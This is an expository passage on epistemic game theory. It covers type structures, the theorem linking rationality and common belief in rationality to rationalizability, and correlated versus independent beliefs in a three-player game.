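Type $v_a$ is certain that Bob will play R, which is irrational for both of his types. So $(D,v_a)$ is eliminated at the second level, and $R_a^2=\{(U,t_a),(M,u_a)\}$. Neither of Bob's types assigns positive probability to $(D,v_a)$, so $R_b^2=R_b^1$, and no further pairs are eliminated. The strategies consistent with RCBR are U and M for Ann and L and C for Bob, which are also the correlated rationalizable strategies.

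One of the four states with RCBR is $(U,t_a,C,u_b)$, in which the players choose the mismatched profile (U, C). Ann is wrong about Bob's choice, and also about his beliefs, since she thinks he is certain of U. Bob is likewise wrong about Ann's choice and beliefs.

To see the third level do some work, add a type $w_b$ of Bob who is certain of $(D,v_a)$. Both L and C are rational for $w_b$, since each pays Bob 1 against D. He believes that Ann is rational, because D is a best reply for $v_a$, but he also believes that she thinks he is irrational. The sets are now:

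| Level | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| $R^1$ | $(U,t_a),(M,u_a),(D,v_a)$ | $(L,t_b),(C,u_b),(L,w_b),(C,w_b)$ |
| $R^2$ | $(U,t_a),(M,u_a)$ | $(L,t_b),(C,u_b),(L,w_b),(C,w_b)$ |
| $R^3$ and later | $(U,t_a),(M,u_a)$ | $(L,t_b),(C,u_b)$ |

Whether a pair $(s_i,t_i)$ belongs to $R_i^m$ depends only on the strategy and the type's first $m$ orders of belief. The first order determines whether the strategy is a best reply. The second is a joint belief about the others' choices and expectations, so it determines whether the type believes that the others are rational, and so on up the hierarchy. Redundant types therefore don't affect which strategies are consistent with RCBR. De Vito (2022), in *Invariance and hierarchy-equivalence*, proves similarly that two structures with the same hierarchies always give the same strategies under a more demanding version of RCBR in which players are also cautious.

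### Two definitions that agree

The recursion isn't the most literal way to write "everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone is rational, and so on". Let $R$ be the product of the sets $R_i$ and, for any product event $E$, let $B(E)$ be the product of the sets $B_i(E_{-i})$. Write $B^2(R)$ for $B(B(R))$, and so on. The literal definition is then

$$R\cap B(R)\cap B^2(R)\cap B^3(R)\cap\cdots.$$

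The two definitions first look different at the third level. The literal definition requires Ann to believe two events separately: that Bob is rational, and that he believes she is rational. The recursive definition requires her to believe the joint event that he is rational and believes she is rational. The definitions agree because believing each of two events with probability one is equivalent to believing with probability one that both hold.

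The first is monotonicity: if $E\subseteq F$, then $B_i(E)\subseteq B_i(F)$. The probability of $F$ is at least that of $E$, so whoever is certain of $E$ is certain of $F$. The second is conjunction:

$$B_i(E\cap F)=B_i(E)\cap B_i(F).$$

If Ann gives probability one to $E$ and to $F$, then she gives probability zero to each of them failing. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is zero, so she gives probability one to $E \cap F$. Conversely, if she gives probability one to $E \cap F$, then by monotonicity she gives probability one to each event.

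Now suppose the definitions agree up to level $m$, so that $R^m=R\cap B(R)\cap\dots\cap B^{m-1}(R)$. Applying conjunction to the right-hand side gives

$$B(R^m)=B(R)\cap B^2(R)\cap\dots\cap B^m(R),$$

and intersecting this with $R^m$ gives $R^{m+1}=R\cap B(R)\cap\dots\cap B^m(R)$. So they agree at the next level too, and hence at every level.

This would not work if "believes" meant "assigns probability at least 0.9". Ann might think it 90 per cent likely that Bob is rational and 90 per cent likely that he believes she is rational, yet only 80 per cent likely that both are true. Dekel and Siniscalchi note that the definitions also differ under the non-monotonic notions of belief that game theorists use to study refinements of rationalizability.

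Conjunction extends to infinite lists of events, since a countable sum of zeros is still zero. If Ann believes each of $R_b^1,R_b^2,\dots$, she therefore believes their intersection, which is $\mathrm{RCBR}_b$. Conversely, if she believes $\mathrm{RCBR}_b$, monotonicity implies that she believes each $R_b^m$. Hence

$$\mathrm{RCBR}_i=R_i\cap B_i(\mathrm{RCBR}_{-i}).$$

A player satisfies RCBR exactly when she is rational and believes that the others satisfy RCBR. This condition is circular in the same way as the definition of a best-reply set, and the proof of the theorem linking RCBR to rationalizability uses this similarity.

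### Common belief in rationality without rationality

The literal definition also separates what players believe from what they do. Common belief in rationality alone is the event

$$CB(R)=B(R)\cap B^2(R)\cap B^3(R)\cap\cdots,$$

which leaves out the first term, $R$. Each set $B_i(E_{-i})$ contains a type either with all of the player's strategies or with none of them, because the condition concerns only the type's belief. So if some type of Ann's satisfies common belief in rationality, it does so whatever Ann plays.

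In the first structure, both types satisfy common belief in rationality, so $CB(R)$ contains all nine states, including the one in which Ann plays M and Bob plays R. In the original version of the second structure, $CB(R)$ excludes only the type $v_a$ and contains 36 of the 54 states. Every strategy of each player appears in at least one of these 36 states, but only four of the states are also in $R$.

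This separation depends on defining a type structure so that a type has a belief about the other players' strategies and types but not about its own player's strategy. In models where players also have correct beliefs about their own strategy and beliefs, a player who believes that she is rational is rational. Dekel and Siniscalchi point out that common belief in rationality is equivalent to RCBR in such models.

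The type structures here leave out players' introspective beliefs about their own choices because an observer would have difficulty eliciting them. If Ann can bet on whether she will play U, she can make sure she wins, so the bet gives her a new reason to choose U or avoid it. Bets on Bob's choice don't have this problem because she doesn't control what he does.

Dekel and Siniscalchi also prefer to allow every type to play every strategy and to state any further restriction on behaviour as an explicit assumption. In a popular alternative due to Robert Aumann, each type comes with a strategy as well as a belief. Choosing a type structure then restricts how a player with a given hierarchy may act, and makes this restriction common belief among the players. For example, if we attached M to Ann's only type in the first structure, the model would contain no state in which Ann is rational, simply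 because of how we set it up.

Heifetz and Samet require each type to be certain of itself, to express what they call the players' self-consciousness. But a type in their model need not include a choice of strategy, and they remark that dropping this certainty requirement would change only a few lines of their paper.

### Complete, terminal and universal structures

The first small structure gives fewer strategies than the second because it contains fewer beliefs. None of Ann's types assigns positive probability to C, so M can't be rational for her, and it is common belief that she is certain of L. Friedenberg and Keisler regard such restrictions as part of the strategic situation, since the structure describes which beliefs the players themselves consider possible. For Dekel and Siniscalchi, a type structure is only a modelling device, and it makes no sense to ask which structure a player's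 hierarchy really belongs to. Both approaches need a way to state that a structure leaves out no beliefs.

A type structure is complete if every belief map is onto, which means that for every player $i$ and every distribution $\mu\in\Delta(S_{-i}\times T_{-i})$ there is a type $t_i$ with $\beta_i(t_i)=\mu$. Friedenberg and Keisler credit the definition to Adam Brandenburger. Neither small structure is complete, since neither has a type for Ann that assigns L and C equal probability. A complete structure for this game must have uncountably many types, because Ann needs a type for every probability of L. Bob in turn needs types with every possible belief about Ann's types.

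A type structure is terminal if it contains every hierarchy that occurs in any type structure for the same game. Terminality therefore compares a structure with all others, whereas completeness concerns beliefs about the types a structure already has. Of the two small structures, the second contains every hierarchy in the first, because $t_a$ and $t_b$ have the same beliefs in both, but the first has no type with the hierarchy of $u_a$. *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (2023) restates terminality as the condition that every other structure has a map into the terminal one that preserves hierarchies.

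Universality, as Heifetz and Samet define it, uses a stricter kind of map, which preserves the beliefs of types directly. A type morphism from one structure to another sends each type $t_i$ to a type $\varphi_i(t_i)$ in such a way that

$$\beta_i^*(\varphi_i(t_i))(E)=\beta_i(t_i)\bigl(\{(s_{-i},t_{-i}):(s_{-i},\varphi_{-i}(t_{-i}))\in E\}\bigr)$$

for every event $E$ in the target structure, whose belief maps are $\beta_i^*$. Sending $t_a$ to $t_a$ and $t_b$ to $t_b$ is a type morphism from the first small structure to the second. A structure is universal if every structure has exactly one type morphism into it. Since type morphisms also preserve hierarchies, a universal structure is terminal.

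There is at most one universal structure, apart from relabelling. If there were two, each would have a morphism into the other. Composing these morphisms, in either order, gives a morphism from a universal structure into itself. The identity map is also such a morphism, and since there is only one, the composition must be the identity. The two morphisms are therefore inverses, so the structures differ only in their labels.

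Authors use "universal" in different senses. Pintér (2018), in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, points out that Heifetz and Samet's universal structure is a terminal object in the category-theoretic sense, which is a stronger condition than terminality as defined above. *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems* (2017) calls a structure universal if it is complete, terminal and free of redundant types.

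It is not obvious that such large structures exist. The best-known construction is in Mertens and Zamir's *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information* (1985), which deals with players' uncertainty about the game itself, such as one another's payoffs. The same method works when the players are uncertain about strategies. It uses the hierarchies themselves as types, so we need to turn Ann's infinite sequence of beliefs into a single distribution over Bob's strategies and his entire hierarchies.

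Brandenburger and Dekel's *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (1993) gives a more elementary construction using Kolmogorov's extension theorem. The theorem implies that a coherent sequence of distributions over longer and longer lists determines a unique distribution over infinite lists if the underlying spaces are well behaved. Finite strategy sets meet this condition, so each coherent hierarchy of Ann's determines a belief about Bob's strategy and his whole hierarchy.

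There is a complication. Ann's own hierarchy may be coherent and yet give positive probability to incoherent hierarchies of Bob's, which do not determine any such belief. Brandenburger and Dekel therefore keep only the hierarchies that are certain that the other player's hierarchy is coherent, then only those that are certain that the other player's hierarchy passes this test too, and so on. Let $H_a$ and $H_b$ be the sets that remain. There is then a one-to-one correspondence

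$$H_a\ \longleftrightarrow\ \Delta(S_b\times H_b),$$

and another with the players exchanged. If we take $T_a=H_a$ and $T_b=H_b$ and use these correspondences as the belief maps, we get a type structure. It is complete because every distribution on the right belongs to some hierarchy on the left. It is also terminal, since it contains the hierarchy of every type in every other structure, and it has no redundant types.

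Mertens and Zamir's proof, like Brandenburger and Dekel's, depends on topological assumptions about which beliefs count as close to one another. Heifetz and Samet show that a universal structure exists without such assumptions. They collect the hierarchies that occur in at least one type structure. Each of these comes from a type that already has a probability distribution, so they don't need an extension theorem to build one. They could not collect all coherent hierarchies, because they had found one that does not extend to a probability distribution over the other players' hierarchies. Pintér later proved, also without topological assumptions, that every hierarchy corresponds to a type, but under a different definition of hierarchy, which excludes Heifetz and Samet's counterexample.

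If the type sets are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the belief maps are continuous, a complete structure for a finite game is also terminal. Without these conditions, it need not be terminal, and some of the hierarchies it lacks may matter for RCBR.

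## The theorem that links common belief in rationality to rationalizability

In both small type structures for Ann and Bob's game, the strategies consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality (RCBR) form a best-reply set: $\{U\}\times\{L\}$ in the first and the whole surviving set, $\{U,M\}\times\{L,C\}$, in the second. Something similar is true of every finite game. To state it, write $\operatorname{proj}_S\mathrm{RCBR}$ for the set of strategy profiles that players choose in at least one state with RCBR. Dekel and Siniscalchi give the theorem in three parts:

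1. In any type structure, $\operatorname{proj}_S\mathrm{RCBR}$ is a full best-reply set.
2. In any complete type structure, $\operatorname{proj}_S\mathrm{RCBR}=S^\infty$.
3. For every full best-reply set $B$, there is a finite type structure in which $\operatorname{proj}_S\mathrm{RCBR}=B$.

Their definition of a type structure requires compact type sets and continuous belief maps, but only the claim about complete structures depends on these conditions. They leave the proofs to earlier papers, though none of the proofs is long.

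### Full best-reply sets

A best-reply set $B$ is full if, for every player $i$ and every $s_i\in B_i$, there is a belief $\mu\in\Delta(B_{-i})$ with

$$s_i\in \mathrm{BR}_i(\mu)\subseteq B_i,$$

where $\mathrm{BR}_i(\mu)$ is the set of all of player $i$'s best replies to $\mu$. In an ordinary best-reply set, it is enough that some belief justifies $s_i$. A full one must also contain every other strategy that the same belief justifies.

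The difference matters only when there are ties. All three non-empty best-reply sets in Ann and Bob's game are full, because each strategy in them is the only best reply to some belief about the others in the set. But suppose we raise Bob's payoff at (U, C) from 1 to 4:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 4 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

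The set $\{U\}\times\{L\}$ is still a best-reply set, since U and L are best replies to each other. But it isn't full, because C is now also a best reply to U. RCBR therefore can't yield exactly this set in any type structure. If Ann plays only U in states with RCBR, then a type of Bob's that satisfies RCBR must be certain of U, and C is as rational for this type as L. In the first small type structure, RCBR now gives $\{U\}\times\{L,C\}$, which is full. Dekel and Siniscalchi make the same point with a different game.

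They trace the requirement to letting every type play every strategy. Rationality allows any best reply, and a type doesn't determine which one the player picks when there are several.

The set $S^\infty$ is always full. In a finite game $S^\infty=\rho(S^\infty)$, so it contains every best reply to every belief about the strategies in it. Since it is the largest best-reply set, it is also the largest full best-reply set.

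### What holds in every type structure

The proof for arbitrary type structures uses the identity $\mathrm{RCBR}_i=R_i\cap B_i(\mathrm{RCBR}_{-i})$ from the previous section. Let $Q_i$ be the set of strategies that player $i$ uses in some pair in $\mathrm{RCBR}_i$. Take any $s_i\in Q_i$, and choose a type $t_i$ with $(s_i,t_i)\in\mathrm{RCBR}_i$. Let $\mu$ be this type's belief about the other players' strategies. Then $s_i$ is a best reply to $\mu$, because the pair is rational. The type gives probability one to $\mathrm{RCBR}_{-i}$, in which the others use only strategies in $Q_{-i}$, so $\mu$ gives probability one to $Q_{-i}$. Hence $Q$ is a best-reply set.

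To see that it is full, let $r_i$ be any other best reply to $\mu$. The pair $(r_i,t_i)$ is also rational, and it satisfies the belief condition because that condition concerns only the type. So $(r_i,t_i)$ is in $\mathrm{RCBR}_i$ and $r_i$ is in $Q_i$.

The set $Q$ can be empty. If Ann's only type is certain that Bob will play R, she is certain that he is irrational, and no state satisfies RCBR. The empty set counts as a full best-reply set because it contains no strategies to justify.

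Because $S^\infty$ contains every best-reply set, players choose strategies in $S^\infty$ at every state with RCBR, whatever the type structure. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, proved a more detailed version of this result, in which a rational player who satisfies $m$ orders of belief in rationality chooses a strategy that survives $m+1$ rounds of deletion.

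The proof is by induction. A rational player chooses a best reply to some belief, so her strategy survives the first round. Suppose that, for every player $j$, every pair in $R_j^m$ has a strategy in $S_j^m$. A player whose pair is in $R_i^{m+1}$ is rational and gives probability one to $R_{-i}^m$, and therefore to $S_{-i}^m$. Her strategy is a best reply to a belief about strategies that survived $m$ rounds, so it survives round $m+1$. The extra round comes from the player's own rationality, which accounts for one deletion even without any belief in the rationality of others.

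In a finite game, then, a finite number of orders of belief is enough to keep players inside $S^\infty$. Ann and Bob's game takes two rounds, so it is enough that both are rational and believe that the other is. In the 3 by 3 game that takes four rounds, three orders of belief are enough. Assuming common belief has the advantage of working for all finite games, however many rounds they take. *Epistemic conditions for rationalizability* (Zambrano, 2008) also gives conditions that lead to correlated rationalizability without common knowledge of rationality, or of anything else.

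### A type structure for every full best-reply set

Let $B$ be a non-empty full best-reply set. We can build a type structure, with one type for each strategy in $B$, in which the strategies consistent with RCBR are exactly those in $B$.

For every $s_i\in B_i$, choose a belief $\mu_{s_i}\in\Delta(B_{-i})$ that justifies $s_i$ and whose best replies all lie in $B_i$. Such a belief exists because $B$ is full. Create a type $t_{s_i}$ and let

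$$\beta_i(t_{s_i})\bigl(s_{-i},\,t_{s_{-i}}\bigr)=\mu_{s_i}(s_{-i})\quad\text{for every } s_{-i}\in B_{-i},$$

where $t_{s_{-i}}$ is the list of types created for the strategies in $s_{-i}$. In words, the type $t_{s_i}$ has the belief about play that justifies $s_i$, and is certain that each opponent has the type that goes with the strategy he plays.

Every matched pair $(s_i,t_{s_i})$ is rational, since $s_i$ is a best reply to $\mu_{s_i}$. Every type is certain that the others are in matched pairs, so every type believes that the others are rational. The matched pairs are therefore in $R^2$ as well as $R^1$. The same argument shows that every type believes $R^2$, and it repeats at every higher level. All matched pairs therefore satisfy RCBR, so every strategy in $B$ is consistent with RCBR.

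No strategy outside $B_i$ appears in $\mathrm{RCBR}_i$. Any pair in $\mathrm{RCBR}_i$ consists of some type $t_{s_i}$ and a best reply to $\mu_{s_i}$, and we chose $\mu_{s_i}$ so that all its best replies are in $B_i$. If we had started from a best-reply set that was not full, a tie could have added a strategy outside it.

The construction gives the first small type structure, with one type for Ann and one for Bob, when we apply it to $\{U\}\times\{L\}$ in the original game. When we apply it to $\{U,M\}\times\{L,C\}$ and justify each strategy by a belief that is certain of one opposing strategy, it gives the second structure without the type $v_a$. RCBR gives the whole surviving set with or without $v_a$. Including $v_a$ makes D rational for Ann, so rationality alone allows her U, M and D, just as the first round of deletion does.

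Friedenberg and Keisler give a general version of this larger structure for two-player games. They create a type for every strategy that survives the first round, and choose each type's belief so that it justifies its strategy and gives probability one to the opponent's strategies that survive as many rounds as possible. This yields a finite structure in which $R^m$ gives exactly $S^m$ at every level $m$, and RCBR gives $S^\infty$.

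### Complete type structures

The finite structures contain only the beliefs we put into them. In a complete structure, for every possible belief about the others' strategies and types, there is a type that holds it, and we have to show that the structure includes the types we need.

We already know that the strategies in $R^m$ lie in $S^m$. We prove by induction on $m$ that in a complete structure they make up all of $S^m$. At level 0 we have deleted no strategies and made no assumptions, so any strategy can be paired with any type. Suppose the claim holds at level $m$, and take a strategy $s_i\in S_i^{m+1}$.

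1. Since $s_i$ survives round $m+1$, it is a best reply to some belief $\mu$ with $\mu(S_{-i}^m)=1$.
2. For every opponent $j$ and every $s_j\in S_j^m$, there is a type $\tau_j(s_j)$ such that $(s_j,\tau_j(s_j))\in R_j^m$. This is the claim at level $m$.
3. Form a belief over strategies and types that gives each profile $s_{-i}$ its probability under $\mu$ and is certain that opponents who play $s_{-i}$ have the types chosen in step 2.
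4. By completeness, player $i$ has a type $t_i$ with this belief.

The strategy $s_i$ is rational for $t_i$, and $t_i$ believes $R_{-i}^m$. Each earlier set $R_{-i}^1,\dots,R_{-i}^{m-1}$ contains $R_{-i}^m$, so $t_i$ believes these sets too. Hence $(s_i,t_i)\in R_i^{m+1}$. Rationality and $m$ orders of belief in rationality therefore give exactly the strategies that survive $m+1$ rounds. This part of the proof uses completeness but not compactness or continuity.

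For RCBR we need more. If $s_i$ is in $S_i^\infty$, the argument gives a suitable type for each level, but it may be a different type each time. We need a single type that works for all levels at once. Let

$$T_i[s_i,m]=\{t_i:(s_i,t_i)\in R_i^m\}$$

be the set of types for which $s_i$ passes level $m$. These sets are non-empty, and each contains the next. We are looking for a type that belongs to all of them.

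This isn't automatic even in a finite game. Deletion in Ann and Bob's game ends after two rounds, but Friedenberg and Keisler point out that in a complete structure the sets $T_a[U,m]$ get strictly smaller at every level, because for every $m$ some types of Ann's satisfy $m$ orders of belief in rationality but not the next one. A sequence of shrinking non-empty sets may have no element in common. For example, no number is in every interval $(0,1/m)$, since any positive number is larger than $1/m$ once $m$ is large enough.

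Compactness and continuity rule this out. In a compact space, a shrinking sequence of non-empty closed sets has a common element, so it is enough to show that each $T_i[s_i,m]$ is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members.

At the first level, $s_i$ must have at least as high an expected payoff as every alternative. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the type because the belief map is continuous. A weak inequality that holds along a convergent sequence of types therefore also holds at the limit, so $T_i[s_i,1]$ is closed. $R_i^1$ combines finitely many such sets, so it is also closed.

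At later levels, the type must also give probability one to $R_{-i}^m$. If every belief in a convergent sequence gives probability one to a closed set, so does the limit. This can fail if the set is not closed. For example, beliefs that give probability one to 1, then to 1/2, then to 1/3 and so on all give probability one to the positive numbers, but their limit gives probability one to zero. So if the sets $R_j^m$ are closed, the sets $T_i[s_i,m+1]$ are closed, and the argument continues to the next level.

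Some type $t_i$ therefore belongs to $T_i[s_i,m]$ for every $m$, and $(s_i,t_i)$ satisfies RCBR. Every strategy in $S^\infty$ is consistent with RCBR, and we have already shown that no other strategy is.

We can't avoid the limit by finding a copy of a small finite structure inside the complete one, because the complete structure may not contain such a copy. In the first small structure, $t_a$ and $t_b$ are certain of each other. Completeness guarantees only that, for each of Bob's types in the structure, Ann has a type that is certain of L and of that type, which doesn't ensure that any two types are certain of each other. Friedenberg and Keisler show that without compactness or without continuity, a complete structure may contain no state with RCBR.

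### The analyst and the players

Suppose an analyst knows the game and assumes RCBR, but doesn't know what else the players believe about each other. If she knew the type structure, she could predict a particular full best-reply set, such as $\{U\}\times\{L\}$. Since she doesn't, she has to allow for every full best-reply set, so her prediction is their player-by-player union, $S^\infty$.

Dekel and Siniscalchi prefer to read the theorem as describing what follows when we know only that the players' belief hierarchies satisfy certain assumptions. They see little use for it once we have elicited a player's whole hierarchy. Her first-order belief then already determines her best replies, so checking whether she also satisfies common belief in rationality would add nothing to the prediction.

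The analyst can't infer RCBR from what she observes, either. Ann might play M out of habit or by accident. But the finite type structures show that RCBR is always a possible explanation for play within a full best-reply set. Dekel and Siniscalchi regard this as the sense in which the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

In the first small structure, neither player considers it possible that Ann expects C, so they have no reason to regard M as a product of strategic reasoning, although the analyst must allow for it. Friedenberg and Keisler therefore ask when the players themselves could see every strategy in $S^\infty$ as the result of such reasoning.

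Friedenberg and Keisler argue that the second small structure does not answer this, even though RCBR gives the whole surviving set there, because the answer would be circular. To build such a structure, we first work out which strategies survive and then supply the beliefs that justify them. We would have to build a new one for another game with the same strategies but different payoffs, sometimes even if the surviving set were the same. If this were allowed as a justification, they argue, we could decide by intuition which behaviour we wanted in a game and then choose assumptions that produce it.

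The construction for full best-reply sets can produce $\{U\}\times\{L\}$, $\{M\}\times\{C\}$ or the whole surviving set $S^\infty$, so the fact that it can produce $S^\infty$ doesn't show that $S^\infty$ is the right answer. A complete structure avoids this problem. Its definition refers to the players' strategy sets but not to their payoffs, so we can fix the structure before we know which strategies will survive.

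Dekel and Siniscalchi value complete structures for a different reason. A structure rich enough to contain all belief hierarchies adds no hidden assumption about beliefs, whereas any smaller structure does. The richer structure also makes the theorem simpler to state.

For RCBR, taking the union over all type structures gives the same set as using a rich structure. This equivalence doesn't extend to some refinements of rationalizability, including Pearce's version for games with an explicit order of moves. Friedenberg and Keisler note that an analyst who applies the relevant conditions across all type structures there may have to allow for strategies that the solution concept excludes.

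### Adding restrictions on beliefs

Sometimes an analyst knows something about what the players expect. She could choose a type structure that leaves out beliefs inconsistent with what she knows, but then the assumption is hard to see. Dekel and Siniscalchi describe an alternative, due to Battigalli and Siniscalchi, in which she states the restriction explicitly.

For each player $i$, let $D_i$ be the set of beliefs about play that the restriction permits. (The usual symbol is $\Delta_i$, which is why the resulting concept has the name $\Delta$-rationalizability.) Start with all strategies, $S_i^{D,0}=S_i$, and in each round keep the strategies that a permitted belief can justify:

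$$S_i^{D,m+1}=\{s_i\in S_i:\ s_i\text{ is a best reply to some }\mu\in D_i\text{ with }\mu(S_{-i}^{D,m})=1\}.$$

The strategies that survive every round are $\Delta$-rationalizable. Each round permits no more beliefs than ordinary deletion does, so the surviving set is the same as under ordinary deletion or smaller.

For example, suppose that Ann gives L a probability of at least 2/3 and that this is common belief, while Bob's beliefs are unrestricted. With the original payoffs, U is then worth at least 8/3 to Ann. D is worth at most 2, since R has a probability of at most 1/3, and M is worth at most 7/3. Only U survives the first round for Ann. In the second round, Bob must be certain of U, so only L survives. The restriction reduces the prediction from $\{U,M\}\times\{L,C\}$ to $\{U\}\times\{L\}$. It doesn't require Ann to be certain of L, but she becomes certain by thinking about Bob's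 reasoning.

A restriction may also conflict with rationality. If Ann must assign R a probability of at least one half, she has no permitted belief left after the first round deletes R, so nothing survives.

Dekel and Siniscalchi state a theorem with the same three parts for the case of restricted beliefs, where full best-reply sets use only permitted beliefs. Their formula combines rationality and common belief in rationality (RCBR) with common belief in the restrictions. Strictly, it must also assume that the restrictions are true, since common belief in a restriction on Ann's expectations doesn't by itself imply that her expectations satisfy it.

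If $D_i$ contains only the beliefs that treat the opponents' choices as independent, the procedure gives Bernheim and Pearce's original concept. Restrictions can also reflect what players have learned from seeing some aspects of past play but not others. According to Dekel and Siniscalchi, the approach is especially useful in games where players are unsure of one another's payoffs.

### Who proved the theorem

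Bernheim and Pearce presented rationalizability in 1984 as the consequence of common knowledge of rationality, but they didn't model players' beliefs about beliefs, which others had already begun to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* names a 1979 paper by Armbruster and Böge as arguably the earliest contribution to the epistemic approach. Tan and Werlang also credit Armbruster and Böge with pioneering the derivation of solution concepts from infinite hierarchies of beliefs. That paper and another from 1979, by Böge and Eisele, included the other players' choices among the things a player is uncertain about. Dekel and Siniscalchi cite both papers in a footnote to the theorem.

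Brandenburger and Dekel's 1987 paper, which many authors cite for the result, contains neither type structures nor the theorem in the form given here. Its model has a finite set of states. Each player has an information partition, which groups together the states she can't tell apart, and a probability distribution conditional on each group. Brandenburger and Dekel start from the premise that common knowledge of rationality implies rationalizability, and for formal proofs they refer to two unpublished papers, one by Tan and Werlang from 1984 and one by Bernheim from 1985.

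They themselves prove that correlated rationalizability is equivalent to a posteriori equilibrium, a concept in which each player's choice is optimal given any information she might receive. They state this for payoffs and then remark that it also holds for actions. The proof is similar to the proofs above. In one direction, they show that the actions the players use form a best-reply set. In the other, an imaginary mediator recommends an action to each player, and each recommendation comes with a belief that justifies it, much as each strategy above has its own type. If we treat a player's information as her type, we can recover the claims that RCBR never leads outside $S^\infty$ and that some finite structure gives all of it. The paper has no counterpart to a complete type structure.

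Tan and Werlang (1988) work directly with the space of all belief hierarchies. They use the term "knowledge" of rationality, but they define it as belief. A player "knows" that the others are rational if every combination of strategy and hierarchy in the support of her belief is rational.

They prove in full the result about $m$ orders of belief and $m+1$ rounds, and its extension to common knowledge of rationality. They also state the converse, that each surviving strategy is justified by some hierarchy consistent with common knowledge of rationality, but refer the reader to a 1986 working paper and Werlang's doctoral thesis of the same year for the proof.

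Later authors divide the credit differently. Dekel and Siniscalchi attribute the whole theorem jointly to Brandenburger and Dekel and to Tan and Werlang. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, credit Brandenburger and Dekel alone, but for the weaker statement that a strategy is correlated rationalizable if and only if a player uses it in some model where rationality is common knowledge. That statement doesn't involve rich structures, so crediting them alone is reasonable.

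Friedenberg and Keisler credit Brandenburger and Dekel with the results about arbitrary and specially built structures, and Tan and Werlang with the result about the universal structure. They add that Tan and Werlang stated the latter without proof. This is true of the converse in the journal article, but not of the other direction. By their account, later authors identified completeness as the key property of the universal structure while trying to prove the result. They call the version for complete structures a folk result and note that it is a special case of a 2002 proposition by Battigalli and Siniscalchi.

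## Independent and correlated beliefs with three or more players

The theorem yields correlated rather than independent rationalizability because the definition of RCBR doesn't restrict how a player's beliefs about one opponent relate to her beliefs about another. The two concepts can make very different predictions in games with three or more players.

A belief $\mu$ of player $i$ is independent if the probability of a profile is the product of the probabilities of the strategies in it:

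$$\mu(s_{-i})=\prod_{j\neq i}\mu_j(s_j),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the belief about opponent $j$ alone. Independent rationalizability is the usual deletion procedure with only these beliefs permitted, so every independent rationalizable strategy is also correlated rationalizable.

### A game in which the concepts disagree

Brandenburger and Dekel show the difference with a three-player game. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A, B or C. Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

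| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U, L** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 1, 1, 0 |
| **U, R** | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **D, L** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| **D, R** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 0, 0, 1 |

For player 3, A is a bet that player 1 will choose U, and C is a bet that player 1 will choose D. B is a bet that players 1 and 2 will match by playing (U, L) or (D, R), and it has a smaller payoff when it wins. If player 3 chooses B, players 1 and 2 want to match. Otherwise, player 1 does better with U and player 2 does better with L.

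Suppose player 3 gives each of the two matches probability one half. Her expected payoff is then 0.5 from A or C and 0.7 from B, so B is her best reply. A is a best reply if she is certain of U, and C is a best reply if she is certain of D. Player 1's best reply is U if she is certain of (L, B) and D if she is certain of (R, B). Similarly, L is a best reply for player 2 if she is certain of (U, B), and R is a best reply if she is certain of (D, B). The first round of deletion therefore removes no strategies, so all 12 profiles survive.

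Now suppose player 3's belief must be independent, with probability $p$ of U and probability $q$ of L. B is then worth

$$0.7\,[\,pq+(1-p)(1-q)\,].$$

The expression in brackets is the chance of a match. It is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, with weights $q$ and $1-q$, so it can't exceed the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. A gives an expected payoff of $p$, C gives $1-p$, and B gives only 70 per cent of the chance of a match. So B is never a best reply to an independent belief, and the first round deletes it. Without B, player 1 always does better with U and player 2 with L, so the second round deletes D and R. The third round deletes C. Only (U, L, A) survives, and each player gets 1.

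No mixed strategy strictly dominates B. A mixture that plays A with probability $\alpha$ and C otherwise yields $\alpha$ against U and $1-\alpha$ against D, and these payoffs can't both exceed 0.7. B is therefore an undominated strategy that is a best reply only to correlated beliefs. This is possible because the set of independent beliefs isn't convex.

The example works for any match payoff from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. B survives with correlated beliefs if a match pays at least 0.5, but with independent beliefs a match must pay at least 1, as much as either of the other bets. The belief that justifies B doesn't have to be extreme. If a match pays 0.7 and player 3 thinks U and D are equally likely, she can choose B as long as she gives a match a probability of at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent, whereas independence would fix that probability at 50 per cent.

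### How a player can believe that separate choices are correlated

Bernheim objected to correlated beliefs because no player's choice can affect another's. Brandenburger and Dekel consider independence appropriate in what they call a "laboratory" situation, where the experimenters include any coordination device in the description of the game, put the players in separate rooms, and then tell them which game they are to play. They find correlated rationalizability more suitable outside the laboratory, where players may be able to coordinate through many signals that the game doesn't mention. One such signal is sunspots, economists' stock example of an event that changes nobody's payoffs but that people might respond to anyway.

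Robert Aumann argued in 1987 for allowing correlation even without such signals. Suppose player 3 knows that players 1 and 2 went to the same business school, but doesn't know what it teaches. She may think it likely that they will act alike, without being able to guess how. Aumann stressed that this involves no collusion between them and that "they may be acting entirely independently". Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, say that correlated beliefs have become more accepted partly because of this argument. They add that the correlation is in one player's subjective belief, and an outside observer may find no correlation in how people actually play.

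In the game above, suppose player 3 thinks the business school is equally likely to teach its students to play U and L or to play D and R. Each graduate follows the teaching with probability $r$, independently of the other. The chance of a match is then $r^2+(1-r)^2$, which is at least 5/7 if $r$ is at least about 0.83. B is then a best reply, although player 3 is sure that neither graduate's choice affects the other's. If she learned that player 1 had chosen U, she would think it more likely that the school teaches U and L, and so more likely that player 2 would choose L.

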